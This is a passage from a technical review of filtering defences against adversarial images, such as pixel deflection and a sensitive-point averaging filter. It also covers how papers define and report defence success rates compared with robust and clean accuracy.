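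That example gives all pixels equal weight, which is the worst case for a selective filter. If instead 50 pixels have weights of size 0.1 and the other 974 have weights of size 0.005, the same budget of 8/255 lowers the score by 0.31, to −0.06. Half of the drop comes from the 50 heavy pixels, and restoring 20 of them would make the score positive again. So a selective filter could in principle work against an attack on every pixel if the classifier's sensitivity is concentrated in a few places and the defender can find them.

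Wang and colleagues class FGSM, BIM and PGD as global attacks and the one-pixel attack as a local one. They justify their filter by pointing to the one-pixel attack, but they tested it only against the three global attacks.

### Pixel deflection

Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, made no attempt to find the pixels that carry the attack. They relied on two observations: classifiers tolerate a little random noise, and attackers spread perturbations over the picture without regard to where the object is. Their filter copies random pixels over their neighbours, mostly in the background:

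1. Estimate which parts of the picture the classifier relies on, as a map with values from 0 to 1.
2. Pick a pixel at random, and a random number between 0 and 1.
3. If the map value at that pixel is lower than the random number, replace the pixel with a random one from a small square window around it. Otherwise leave it alone.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Remove noise from the whole picture with wavelets.

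A pixel with a map value of 0.9 therefore changes only 10% of the times the filter selects it, and one with a value of 0.1 changes 90% of the time.

The map in step 1 is a variant of the class activation map. A convolutional network's last convolutional layer produces a stack of coarse grids, each of which responds to some visual feature. For a class c, the activation map M_c adds up these grids, weighted by how much each one counts towards c. The obvious choice for c is the most probable class, but on an adversarial image that class is wrong. Prakash and colleagues found that attacks tend to leave the other leading classes in place, so they average the maps of the five most probable classes:

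M = M₁/2 + M₂/4 + M₃/8 + M₄/16 + M₅/32

They then divide M by its largest value.

Step 5 rewrites the picture as a sum of wavelets and applies soft-thresholding, which moves every coefficient towards zero by a threshold T and sets those smaller than T to zero. With T = 5, a coefficient of 3 becomes 0 and 40 becomes 35. The filter sets T separately for each band of detail, as σ²/σₓ, where σ is the assumed strength of the noise and σₓ measures how much the picture's own coefficients vary in that band. With σ = 0.04, a band with strong detail (σₓ = 0.2) has a T of 0.008 and loses little, while a nearly empty band (σₓ = 0.02) has a T of 0.08 and loses almost everything.

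Prakash and colleagues used σ = 0.04, a window size of 10 and 100 deflections, which change about 0.1% of the pixels. They chose these settings on 300 ImageNet pictures and tested them on others that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. Their attacks include JSMA, which changes the pixels with the most influence on the output, and L-BFGS, which Szegedy and colleagues used to search for the smallest perturbation. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

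| Attack | No filter | Wavelets only | Deflection only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 98.7 | 97.4 | 98.9 |
| FGSM | 20.0 | 40.6 | 79.7 | 81.5 |
| BIM | 14.1 | 31.2 | 82.4 | 83.7 |
| DeepFool | 26.3 | 61.1 | 86.3 | 90.3 |
| JSMA | 25.5 | 89.1 | 95.7 | 97.0 |
| L-BFGS | 12.1 | 67.2 | 90.3 | 91.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 4.8 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 98.0 |

The last column gives the majority vote of ten runs, since the filter is random. Single runs scored up to 5.5 points lower.

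Deflection accounts for most of the filter's effect against FGSM and BIM. It leaves 99.9% of the pixels unchanged, so it cannot be removing the perturbation. It probably pushes images that lie just past the boundary between two labels back across it, while clean images lie further from the boundary. DeepFool, L-BFGS and Carlini-Wagner are designed to leave images just past the boundary, and this version of BIM stopped as soon as the label changed. When Prakash and colleagues made the perturbations larger, accuracy with the filter fell to 70.4% under FGSM and 72.5% under BIM.

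Choosing pixels with the activation map made little difference. Without the wavelet step, the map raised the share of adversarial images repaired by the filter for three attacks, by 3.2 percentage points for BIM, 2.1 for Carlini-Wagner and 1.1 for FGSM, and lowered it by 0.3 for DeepFool. Prakash and colleagues describe the attacks as white-box because the attacker knows the classifier's weights, but the attacker did not know about the filter, so the test was grey-box. Adaptive attacks later defeated pixel deflection.

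Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025) make the opposite choice of pixels in *Divide and Conquer*. They add noise to the picture and then use a generative model to remove it. They argue that weak noise leaves the perturbation in place, while strong noise everywhere destroys the content, so they apply strong noise only where the classifier's internal activations are high and weak noise elsewhere. They think perturbations in those regions do the most harm, whereas Prakash and colleagues protect the same regions because the classifier needs them. Both arguments are sound, but a method that disturbs the important regions needs a good way to rebuild them, and the generative model is much more powerful than copying a nearby pixel.

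### The progressive defence

Wang and colleagues also aim at the pixels that matter most to the classifier, but they rebuild them with a simple average. They define a sensitive point as a pixel where a slight change makes the network predict wrongly, and extend the term to sets of pixels that have this effect together. To find d such points in a received picture X, they look for a change s that minimises

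f(X + s), subject to ‖s‖₀ ≤ d

where f is the probability of the label that the classifier currently gives, and ‖s‖₀ is the number of pixels that s changes. Nothing in this formula keeps the change slight, since each chosen pixel may take any colour.

This is the problem that a few-pixel attacker solves, and Wang and colleagues solve it with nearly the same search as Su and colleagues:

1. Generate 400 random candidates. Each lists d pixels with a new colour for each, so it consists of 5d numbers.
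2. For each candidate, build a rival from three others with the formula v = a + 0.5 · (b − c). Redraw any number that falls outside the permitted range.
3. Mix the two. Take each number from the rival with probability 0.8 and from the old candidate otherwise.
4. Apply the mixture to the picture and run the classifier. Keep the mixture if the current label's probability is no higher than with the old candidate.
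5. Stop as soon as a candidate changes the label, or after 100 generations.
6. Discard the colours and keep the d locations. In the received picture, replace the pixel at each location with the average of its eight neighbours. A pixel at the edge has five neighbours and one in a corner has three.
7. Classify the filtered picture.

The pseudocode for step 6 writes the average to the wrong pixel, but the text and formula are clear. Wang and colleagues do not specify which candidate to use if the label never changes, though the natural choice is the one that lowered the probability most.

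The default value of d is 10, and the experiments also used 1, 50 and 100. The filter repaired more adversarial images as d increased, and at every value of d it repaired far more FGSM images than PGD images.

Step 4 runs the classifier once per candidate per generation, so the search needs up to 400 × 100 = 40,000 evaluations for a single picture, plus 400 for the initial population. Ordinary classification takes one evaluation, and a median filter adds none. A device that classifies 1,000 pictures a second could take 40 seconds to filter each one. The search often stops early. Su and colleagues needed 12,400 to 20,000 evaluations on average for their one-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10 pictures, and a search that may change ten pixels should usually finish sooner. Replacing ten pixels takes almost no computation, but finding them still takes thousands of times more than classifying the picture.

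Wang and colleagues report that their method halves computation time on average, but they publish no timings. In places they describe this as a saving in training time, which is plausible because their filter needs no training and the defences they compare it with do. A saving in training time does not mean that the filter takes little computation to run.

A defender with access to the network could find sensitive points much faster by using gradients, but measurements in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* suggest that this would be unreliable. The correlation between the effect the gradient predicted for giving one more pixel a new colour and the true effect was only 0.10 to 0.28 for nine CIFAR-10 classifiers, and −0.21 to 0.04 for five ImageNet classifiers. A gradient describes the effect of a slight change to a pixel, and these changes are large.

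### What an average of neighbours can remove

Let o be the original value of a sensitive point, and let m be the average of its neighbours' original values. If the attacker has changed the neighbours too, by δ₁ to δ₈, the filter gives the point the value m + (δ₁ + … + δ₈)/8. Its remaining error is

(m − o) + (δ₁ + … + δ₈)/8

The first part is picture detail that the filter destroys. The second is perturbation that it brings in from the neighbours.

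In a one-pixel attack, the second part is zero. Under FGSM, the result depends on the pattern of the perturbation, as it does for a mean filter. The average removes nothing if all the neighbours have moved in the same direction as the sensitive point, and about two-thirds of the perturbation at that point if the directions are random. Each replacement corrects only one point, so in the linear example with equal weights, ten replacements would recover about 0.002 of the 0.32 that the cat's score had lost.

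Wang and colleagues chose the average because they expected sensitive points to differ more from their neighbours than other pixels do. That is reasonable for a pixel that an attacker has turned white. But FGSM with a budget of 8 brightness levels changes a sensitive point and each pixel around it by that amount, so the sensitive point does not stand out.

The filter can easily destroy detail that is larger than the perturbation. Suppose a dark pixel lies on the border between an area of brightness 50 and one of brightness 200, with five dark neighbours and three bright ones. Their average is about 106, so the filter changes the pixel by 56 levels, seven times the attacker's limit. When this filter repairs an FGSM image, it may well work as pixel deflection does, by disturbing an image that is close to the decision boundary.

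If disturbing the pixels is what matters, replacing them with an average may be a poor choice. Prakash and colleagues compared replacing a pixel with the average of its window and replacing it with a random pixel from that window. With a window size of 5, mean accuracy over their six attacks was 83.6% with the average and 86.7% with the random pixel. With a window size of 10, it was 72.3% and 87.5%. The gap was smaller with the smaller window, so we can't tell from these results how the two would compare over only the eight nearest neighbours.

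### What the search does to a clean picture

The search has to run on every image, adversarial or clean, and it always looks for pixels whose alteration would weaken the current label. This helps when the image is adversarial, because that label is wrong. But when the image is clean and the classifier has labeled it correctly, the defender is in effect attacking it, because the search selects the pixels on which the correct label most depends.

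A search for pixels that can change a picture's label will usually find some. Su and colleagues could change the label of up to 35% of CIFAR-10 pictures with one pixel, and they cite an earlier attack that changed the label of about 98% with some 30 pixels. The progressive defence is less destructive than these attacks because it replaces the colours that did the damage with averages. In a smooth area this changes almost nothing. But according to one of the studies that Morshed and colleagues reviewed, one-pixel attacks tend to hit edges and object boundaries, where averaging does the most harm. In the worst case, if the filter moved 100 pixels of the clean cat by 56 levels each, all in the harmful direction, the score would fall from 0.25 to 0.03. Many pictures start with a smaller margin than this cat.

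Wang and colleagues give no accuracy for clean pictures after filtering, so the published results don't show how much damage the filter does in practice. Prakash and colleagues report that the classifier correctly labelled 98.3% of clean pictures after a single run of pixel deflection.

*Saliuitl* (Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) attempts to repair a picture only if it first detects an adversarial patch, a visible area that an attacker fills with a computed pattern. The repair can therefore harm a clean picture only after a false alarm, but any attack that the detector misses reaches the classifier unfiltered.

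## What a defence success rate counts

Wang and colleagues judge the progressive defence by its defence success rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier labels correctly after filtering. Many papers on filters do the same. The rate is easy to compute, but papers define it differently, and two systems with the same rate can differ widely in accuracy.

### The formula

Kurakin and colleagues gave an exact definition for their printed and photographed adversarial images, under the name destruction rate:

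d = Σ C(xₖ, yₖ) · [1 − C(x′ₖ, yₖ)] · C(T(x′ₖ), yₖ) / Σ C(xₖ, yₖ) · [1 − C(x′ₖ, yₖ)]

Both sums run over all the pictures in the test, from k = 1 to n. The terms are:

- xₖ is an original picture and yₖ is its true label.
- x′ₖ is the attacker's altered version of that picture.
- T is any transformation of a picture. For a filter, T is g.
- C(x, y) is 1 if the classifier gives picture x the label y, and 0 if it gives any other label. The term 1 − C(x, y) is therefore 1 when the classifier does not answer y.

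Each factor is 0 or 1, so a product is 1 only when all its factors are 1. The denominator counts the pictures that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The numerator counts how many of those pictures the classifier labels correctly again after the transformation. When T is a filter, the destruction rate is the defence success rate.

The first factor, C(xₖ, yₖ), removes pictures that the classifier got wrong before the attack. The second removes pictures on which the attack failed. Kurakin and colleagues need the second factor because they call every picture that an attack produces "adversarial", whether or not it fools the classifier. Without this factor, a filter would get credit for pictures that the classifier would have labelled correctly anyway.

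On ImageNet, researchers often also count an answer as correct if the true label is among the classifier's five most probable classes ("top-5"). This changes the meaning of C everywhere in the formula. The attack has to push the true label out of the top five, and the filter only has to bring it back in. Kurakin and colleagues found that the top-5 destruction rate is typically higher than the ordinary one, so a rate is hard to interpret unless the paper states which version it used.

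### The same rate under two attacks

Three other measures describe the same experiment. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attacker gets a wrong label. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the system still labels correctly under a stated attack. The drop in clean accuracy is how many percentage points of accuracy the system loses on unattacked images because of the filter.

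Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test pictures correctly. Attack A changes the labels of 720 of the 900, and a filter restores 504 of those. Attack B, which is weaker, changes the labels of 90 of the 900, and the filter restores 63. Under each attack, the filter also makes the classifier mislabel 10% of the pictures whose correct labels the attack did not change, and it corrects none of the 100 pictures that were mislabelled before the attack.

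| Original | After attack | After filtering | Pictures, attack A | Pictures, attack B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | 504 | 63 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 216 | 27 |
| Right | Right | Right | 162 | 729 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 18 | 81 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 100 | 100 |

The defence success rate uses only the top two rows. It is 504/720 = 70% for attack A and 63/90 = 70% for attack B. Robust accuracy adds the first and third rows and divides by 1,000:

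| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate without the filter | 80% | 10% |
| Defence success rate | 70% | 70% |
| Robust accuracy without the filter | 18.0% | 81.0% |
| Robust accuracy with the filter | 66.6% | 79.2% |

The filter raises accuracy by 48.6 points under attack A and lowers it by 1.8 points under attack B. Under attack B the system would do better without the filter, even though the filter repairs 70% of the successful adversarial images. (The attack success rates here take the 900 correctly labelled pictures as the attacked ones. Dividing by all 1,000 would give 72% and 9%.)

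If the filter also makes the classifier mislabel 10% of the 900 clean pictures it had labelled correctly, that adds 90 errors. Accuracy on clean pictures then falls 9 points, from 90% to 81%.

The general relation is short. Let a be the accuracy on clean pictures without the filter, s the attack success rate on the pictures the classifier had right, d the defence success rate and q the share of unflipped correct pictures that the filter spoils. Then

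robust accuracy = a · [s · d + (1 − s) · (1 − q)]

Without the filter it would be a · (1 − s), so the filter helps only if s · d > (1 − s) · q, or s > q/(q + d). With d = 0.7 and q = 0.1, the filter helps only if the attack flips more than 12.5% of the correctly classified pictures. A paper that reports only d leaves out a, s and q.

Kurakin and colleagues' measurements show the same effect. They used FGSM with a budget of 16/255 to alter 102 randomly chosen pictures. The classifier labelled 36.3% of these correctly before they were printed and photographed and 36.4% afterwards, yet the destruction rate was 12.5%. The process must have caused about as many new errors as it corrected, but the destruction rate counts only the corrections.

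The loss of accuracy on clean pictures matters more when attacks are rare. In the example, the filter raises accuracy by 48.6 points on pictures altered by attack A and lowers it by 9 points on the rest, so it improves overall accuracy only when the attacker alters more than about 16% of all incoming pictures. Overall accuracy treats all errors as equally bad, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a mistake chosen by an attacker may do far more harm than a random one. They also think that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable where attacks are very unlikely and such mistakes do little harm. They recommend that every paper on a defence report accuracy on clean pictures.

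### What the rate measures well

The defence success rate measures how well the filter works, separately from the classifier's own errors. Guo and colleagues treated their network's 76% accuracy on clean pictures as the highest it could reach with a filter in front of it. They say quilting successfully defends against 80–90% of black-box attacks, although accuracy was only about 64–66%. They do not show the calculation, but dividing that accuracy by 76% gives about 85%.

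This makes the rate useful for developing filters. A developer can test whether a new filter undoes perturbations by putting it in front of a mediocre classifier, without the classifier's ordinary mistakes affecting the result.

It is also a better guide than the distance between the filtered image and the original. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022) compares networks that remove perturbations, using PGD images made from CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. One network was trained only to reduce the pixel-by-pixel error. After it cleaned the images, the classifier gave them the same label as the originals in 9.9% of cases. Another network left a slightly larger pixel error, but the labels matched in 71.8% of cases. A small error can change the label if it points in the wrong direction, as in the linear example from the first section.

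### Four meanings of success

Published work uses more than one definition of defence success rate. *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a survey, lists the results of many defences in a table with a column for defence success. The entry for one defence is an accuracy that rose from 32% to 70%, and the entry for another is an error rate that fell to 17.9%. The survey marks several of the accuracies in the table "Not clearly articulated".

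Success can mean that the classifier gives the picture's true label after filtering. The destruction rate uses this definition, and so do Wang and colleagues. Because their search for sensitive points is random, they run it three times and report the average.

A defence can be counted as successful when it restores the classifier's original prediction. Guo and colleagues state the aim of a defence this way, though their tables report ordinary accuracy. This definition gives the same result as requiring the true label when the classifier was right about the clean picture, but can give a different result when it was wrong. Suppose the classifier took a clean picture of a wolf for a dog, and an attack changed the answer to "cat". A filter that brings back "dog" succeeds by this definition but fails if success requires the true label.

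Guo and colleagues define attack success as the share of all pictures whose predicted label changes. An attack would therefore count as a success even if it changed the label from an incorrect "dog" to the correct "wolf". Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ in how they define success, and that some do not require the classifier to have labelled the original picture correctly.

**The attacker's label goes away.** By this measure, the filter succeeds if the classifier outputs any label other than the attacker's. This is a very weak test when there are many classes. A filter that replaced every image with the same photograph of a frog would make the classifier useless, but it would still remove the attacker's label almost every time on ImageNet.

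Ratzlaff and Li report results by all three of these definitions for their trained bilateral filter. One of their attacks was the momentum iterative method, a version of BIM that carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps. With Inception v3 as the classifier, their results under this attack were:

| What counts as success | Share of pictures |
|---|---|
| The prediction is no longer the attacker's label | 96.4% |
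| The original prediction is among the top five | 79.1% |
| The true label is among the top five | 74.6% |
| The true label is the top prediction | 63.1% |

The highest and lowest figures differ by 33 percentage points. On about a third of the pictures, the filter seems to have changed one wrong label to another. Part of the gap between the other figures comes from the classifier, whose top prediction was correct for only 78.8% of clean pictures.

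*Denoising and Verification Cross-Layer Ensemble Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Chow, Wei and colleagues, 2019) defines the defence success rate as the share of adversarial images that its system repairs plus the share that it cannot repair but flags as adversarial.

One of their systems uses two denoising autoencoders, which are networks trained to remove artificial noise from pictures. One was trained on Gaussian noise and the other on random black and white dots. If the classifier gives the two cleaned versions different labels, the system flags the picture. Against an L∞ Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST, the first autoencoder alone restored the true label in 94% of cases and the second in 3%. The combined system restored the true label in 2% of cases and flagged 93%. The defence success rate counts both outcomes, so it was 95%, slightly higher than for the first autoencoder alone,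 even though the combined system almost never produced a correct label.

Whether flagging an adversarial picture is as good as repairing it depends on the use. A door lock can reject an uncertain face and ask for a key, but a car cannot refuse to read a road sign. Filters also flag some clean pictures by mistake, and the sum of correctly labelled and flagged pictures does not show these false alarms. Chow and colleagues even report this sum for clean CIFAR-10 pictures, where false alarms raise the total. The two-autoencoder system labelled 87.7% correctly and wrongly flagged 6.6%, for a total of 94.3%.

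For systems that can reject images, Carlini and colleagues recommend a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It plots the share of adversarial images that the detector catches against the share of clean images that it wrongly rejects, at every threshold. A reader can then choose a tolerable rate of false alarms and see what share of adversarial images the detector catches at that rate.

### Unflipped pictures in the denominator

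Chow and colleagues also differ from Kurakin and colleagues in what they divided by. They started with 100 pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly and divided by all 100, including those on which the attack failed. On MNIST, FGSM fooled the undefended classifier on only 46 of the 100, so a system with no defence would have a defence success rate of 54%. The autoencoder trained on black and white dots scored 40%, which is worse than having no defence.

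Their strongest system, which adds a vote among several classifiers, labelled 87 of these 100 pictures correctly. That published total is consistent with a destruction rate of 72%, if the system restored 33 of the 46 flipped pictures and spoiled none of the 54 that needed no repair, or of 100%, if it restored all 46 and spoiled 13 of the 54.

Chow and colleagues also distinguish between a targeted attack that produces the wrong label the attacker chose and one that produces any wrong label. When they aimed JSMA on MNIST at the class to which the classifier gave the lowest probability, the attack produced that label for 43% of pictures and some wrong label for 53%. A defender has to repair all of the 53%.

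### Success rates beside accuracies

Mixing up the measures can reverse a comparison. Wang and colleagues list their defence success rate of 84.26% against FGSM on CIFAR-10 beside 57.73%, 77.23% and 82.71% for three other defences, and conclude that theirs is the best against this attack. The figures of 57.73% and 77.23% match classification accuracies in Wang and Yu's *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019). Both come from networks trained on perturbed images, not from filters. The network with 57.73% labelled only 75.30% of clean pictures correctly, so most of its shortfall from 100% comes from errors it makes without an attack, not from failed repairs.

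A rough conversion to accuracy shows how much this matters. Wang and colleagues report that FGSM, at the strength they chose, flipped 82.79% of their validation pictures, but they do not say which network this refers to. If it was their ResNet, which classified 91.15% of clean pictures correctly, the attack left 8.36% of all pictures correctly classified. Restoring 84.26% of the flipped pictures adds 69.8 percentage points. Accuracy with the filter would then be between 69.8% and 78.1%, depending on how many of the unflipped pictures it spoiled. The seven-point lead over 77.23% would shrink to less than one point at best, and could become a deficit of more than seven.

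The conversion shows only that the published ranking does not follow from the published numbers. The comparison is still unfair, because Wang and Yu's attacker computed the images on a separately trained network, within a perturbation budget of 8/256, whereas Wang and colleagues attacked the classifier itself with a setting that changed the predicted class of most of the pictures.

### Which pictures enter the test

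The defence success rate doesn't count pictures that the classifier gets wrong only because of the filter. *Learning Defense Transformers for Counterattacking Adversarial Examples* (2021) reports that a random affine transformation, which may shift, rotate, stretch or slant a picture, cut accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures from 93.51% to 36.98%, a loss of about 60% of the pictures that the classifier had right. If a filter did the same damage in the 1,000-picture example and still restored 63 of the 90 pictures flipped by attack B, its defence success rate would remain 70%, but accuracy under the attack would fall from 81.0% to about 38%.

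The rate can also miss a benefit. On CIFAR-100, the same paper found that its learned transformation gave higher accuracy on FGSM images, 75.54%, than the unprotected classifier had on clean ones. The paper suggests that the transformation corrected some images that the classifier had got wrong before the attack. The destruction rate leaves such images out. However, the defence had trained on FGSM images, and FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so the defence may instead have learned to infer the label from the perturbation. Wang and Yu call this label leakage. When they trained networks on FGSM images for one comparison, they avoided it by computing the perturbation from the classifier's most likely class instead of the true label.

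Wang and colleagues drew pictures at random and replaced each one that the attack could not flip, until they had 10,000 successful adversarial images for each attack. This is legitimate, since the destruction rate counts only such pictures, but the result then leaves out the attack success rate. At the weakest setting they mention, FGSM flipped 130 of about 10,000 pictures, so a defence success rate for that attack would describe only 1.3% of the pictures. Where a classifier's low accuracy left too few pictures to attack, they also allowed several adversarial images from the same original, which gives easily fooled pictures extra weight.

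In a second experiment, Kurakin and colleagues kept only pictures that the classifier labelled correctly at first and then, once they were perturbed, mislabelled with a confidence of at least 80%. For BIM at 16/255, this raised the destruction rate from 40.4% to 60.0%. They suspect that perturbations which produce very high confidence depend on fine details that are lost when the picture is photographed. The test had only about 100 pictures, but it suggests that a confidence threshold can change the rate considerably.

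A defence success rate computed only on successful attacks can fall when nothing has got worse. Attack A, for example, flips 720 pictures, and the filter restores 504 of them. If the defender improves the classifier so that 420 of those 504 no longer flip, and the filter leaves them correct, the final labels stay the same and accuracy is still 66.6%. But only 300 pictures now flip, and the filter restores 84 of them. The defence success rate drops from 70% to 28% because the 420 easy cases are no longer counted. Rates for different classifiers are therefore hard to compare even when the filter and the attack are the same.

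Of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures that Wang and colleagues attacked, 8,333 came from the classifier's training set and 1,667 from the test set. For MNIST the numbers were 8,571 and 1,429. A classifier is usually more accurate on its training pictures than on new ones, and this may also hold after a filter has damaged the pictures, which would inflate the success rate. The test-set rate is the one that matters, because a deployed system has to classify new pictures, but Wang and colleagues do not give separate results for the two groups. An overall rate of 84.26% would be consistent with 87.1% on training pictures and 70% on test pictures.

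### Several attacks on the same picture

Most papers report one defence success rate per attack, but an attacker can try several attacks on each picture. The separate rates do not show how many pictures the filter protects against all of them. Suppose attacks C and D both flip the same 100 pictures, and a filter restores 70 of them under each. The filter withstands both attacks on 70 pictures if it fails on the same 30 each time, but on only 40 if the two sets of failures do not overlap.

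Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result over all the attacks for each picture, then averaging over the pictures. Averaging over the pictures for each attack and reporting the lowest average gives a figure at least as high, and often higher. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) builds this rule into AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, by counting a picture as lost if any of the four succeeds. The paper reports clean and robust accuracy on the whole test set for MNIST and CIFAR, and on 1,000 validation pictures for ImageNet.

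According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is now the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for adversarial robustness. Studies of filters that report only defence success rates cannot be compared with RobustBench results, because calculating robust accuracy from that rate also requires knowing how many images each attack caused the classifier to get wrong and how many the filter did.

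## How the strength of the attack changes the success rate

A filter may repair most of the adversarial images from one attack and almost none from another. The usual explanation is that the second attack is stronger, but an attack can be strong in several ways:

- A larger budget ε lets the attacker change each pixel more.
- More steps, of a suitable size, let the attacker make better use of the same budget.
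- The attacker can stop as soon as the label is wrong, or continue until the classifier gives the wrong label with high confidence.
- The attacker can look for a perturbation that still works after blurring, noise or some other disturbance, even without knowing which filter the defender uses.

### Why a slight disturbance can be enough

In the linear example, a filter has to cancel more than a fifth of the drop in the cat's score to restore the label. If the attacker had stopped at a score of −0.001, cancelling 0.4% of the drop would have been enough. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack at its lowest confidence setting look for images that barely cross the decision boundary, so a filter that weakens their perturbations even slightly should restore the correct label for many of them.

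Random noise adds a second perturbation to the image rather than weakening the first. If the boundary between two labels were flat, as it is for a linear classifier, noise would push an image just past the boundary back across it about half the time. It can do so more often only if the boundary curves around the adversarial image.

Suppose the region with the wrong label is a ball of radius 1, and the attacker leaves the image 0.01 inside its surface. In an image with thousands of pixels, random noise is almost at right angles to any given direction, including the line to the centre, so it moves the image sideways. By Pythagoras' theorem, a sideways move of 0.15 takes the image to a distance of √(0.99² + 0.15²) ≈ 1.001 from the centre, just outside the ball. An image 0.25 inside the surface would have to move sideways by more than 0.66 to leave the ball.

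There is some evidence that the boundaries of real label regions curve strongly, although the regions are not balls. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, computed the second derivatives of the classifier's output with respect to the pixels. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these derivatives, which measures how sharply the output can bend, was on average about ten times as high at adversarial images as at the originals. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because they measured the curvature of the output rather than of the boundary.

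A filter can also disturb an image too much. Dziedzic and Krishnan took an adversarial ImageNet picture, added Gaussian noise of increasing strength, and classified 100 noisy copies at each level. With little noise the classifier kept the attacker's label, with more it returned to the original label, and with a lot it gave a third label. They call the middle range of noise levels the recovery window. When they moved the adversarial image further from the original, the window narrowed and eventually disappeared.

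### Printed and photographed images

In their best-known experiment, Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial pictures and photographed the pages instead of filtering them, which disturbs a picture much as a filter would. They tested three attacks, each at budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness levels out of 255. The attacks were FGSM, BIM and a version of BIM that steers each picture towards the class the classifier rates least likely.

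Each attack and budget was tested on two sets of 102 pictures, one chosen at random and one limited to pictures whose label the attack had changed with at least 80% confidence. The clean and adversarial versions were printed together and photographed by hand, and QR codes in the corners of the pages were used to straighten and crop each picture automatically. The table gives the destruction rate, which is the percentage of successful adversarial images that the classifier labelled correctly in the photograph.

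| Budget | FGSM, random | FGSM, selected | BIM, random | BIM, selected | Least likely, random | Least likely, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 61.1 | 49.5 | 71.7 | 80.8 | 82.1 | 93.1 |
| 4/255 | 46.7 | 32.4 | 52.4 | 77.5 | 90.3 | 91.9 |
| 8/255 | 33.3 | 14.6 | 52.1 | 64.7 | 86.3 | 88.9 |
| 16/255 | 12.5 | 5.1 | 40.4 | 60.0 | 72.2 | 87.5 |

For FGSM on random pictures, the rate falls from 61.1% to 12.5% as the budget grows. Before printing, the classifier labelled 35.3% of the adversarial images correctly at 2/255 and 36.3% at 16/255, so the larger budget did not produce more wrong labels, but it made them much harder to undo. Judged only by the attack success rate, the two attacks would have looked equally strong.

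At the same budget, BIM's images lost their adversarial effect more often than FGSM's after being printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to BIM's small steps, which adjust the pixels to one another so finely that printing and photographing disrupt the adjustments. BIM also does not always use the whole budget, so its perturbations may be smaller, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. The order does not hold for every filter, since the progressive defence repaired far more FGSM images than PGD images.

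Selecting pictures for confidence lowered the destruction rate for FGSM, as one would expect if confident errors lie further past the boundary. For BIM, it raised the rate at every budget. This surprised Kurakin and colleagues, but it fits their explanation based on BIM's fine adjustments.

These rates come from few pictures. A random set has 102, but the rate covers only those whose label the attack changed, which seems to have been about 36 to 63 pictures for FGSM and BIM. The 12.5% rate matches 6 pictures out of 48, and 61.1% matches 22 out of 36. If those counts are right, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 6–25% and 45–75%, and chance is very unlikely to explain the fall. The difference between FGSM and BIM at 2/255 could easily be chance. The random sets also differed from one another, as the same classifier correctly labelled between 71.6% and 85.3% of the clean pictures, depending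 on the set.

Kurakin and colleagues then used a computer to apply one change at a time to 1,000 pictures, all attacked at a strength of 16/255. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80–90% of the iterative attacks, but none undid them all. FGSM was again the hardest to undo. Changing the brightness or contrast undid less than 5% of the FGSM and BIM images and less than 20% of those aimed at the least likely class. These rates are low because lowering the contrast shrinks the picture and the perturbation by the same factor, and changing the brightness adds the same amount to every pixel, so neither does much to separate the perturbation from the picture.

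### Different filters against minimal attacks

Dziedzic and Krishnan compared five disturbances: rounding the brightness levels, removing high frequencies, keeping only the strongest patterns (SVD compression), adding uniform noise, and adding Gaussian noise. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with 40 steps of PGD and an ImageNet classifier with the Carlini-Wagner attack, and tuned both attacks to change the pictures as little as possible. The attacker did not know about the disturbance.

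Without a defence, accuracy on the attacked pictures was 0%. At its best setting, each kind of disturbance raised accuracy to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, or about nine-tenths of the accuracy on clean pictures (93.6% and 76.1%). Accuracy peaked at about the same L2 size for every kind of disturbance. The researchers concluded that the size of a disturbance matters more than its kind, and that a filter designed for natural images, such as one based on frequencies, has no particular advantage. The peaks come from curves measured on the test pictures, so they are upper limits for a defender who has to choose a setting in advance.

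An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) applied JPEG compression at quality 75 to FGSM images made from the whole ImageNet validation set. OverFeat, the early network they used as the classifier, labelled 58% of the clean images correctly.

| Budget | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy after JPEG | Gain (points) |
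|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% | 25 |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% | 15 |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% | 8 |

To test whether any change of the same size would work as well as JPEG, the researchers took the change JPEG had made to each adversarial image at 1/255, shuffled it randomly among the pixels, and added the result to the image instead. Accuracy was 23% with JPEG and 7% with the shuffled change, so JPEG's effect on these images depended on where it made its changes.

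The two findings can both be right. FGSM moves every pixel by a fixed amount, even when a smaller change would have been enough, so many of its images probably lie well past the boundary. For those, a filter has to weaken the perturbation itself. Shuffled JPEG changes may also make OverFeat less accurate on any image, a possibility Dziugaite and colleagues left open because they did not try them on clean pictures. Either way, the claim that almost any disturbance works is well supported only for attacks that stop close to the boundary.

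### Going further past the boundary

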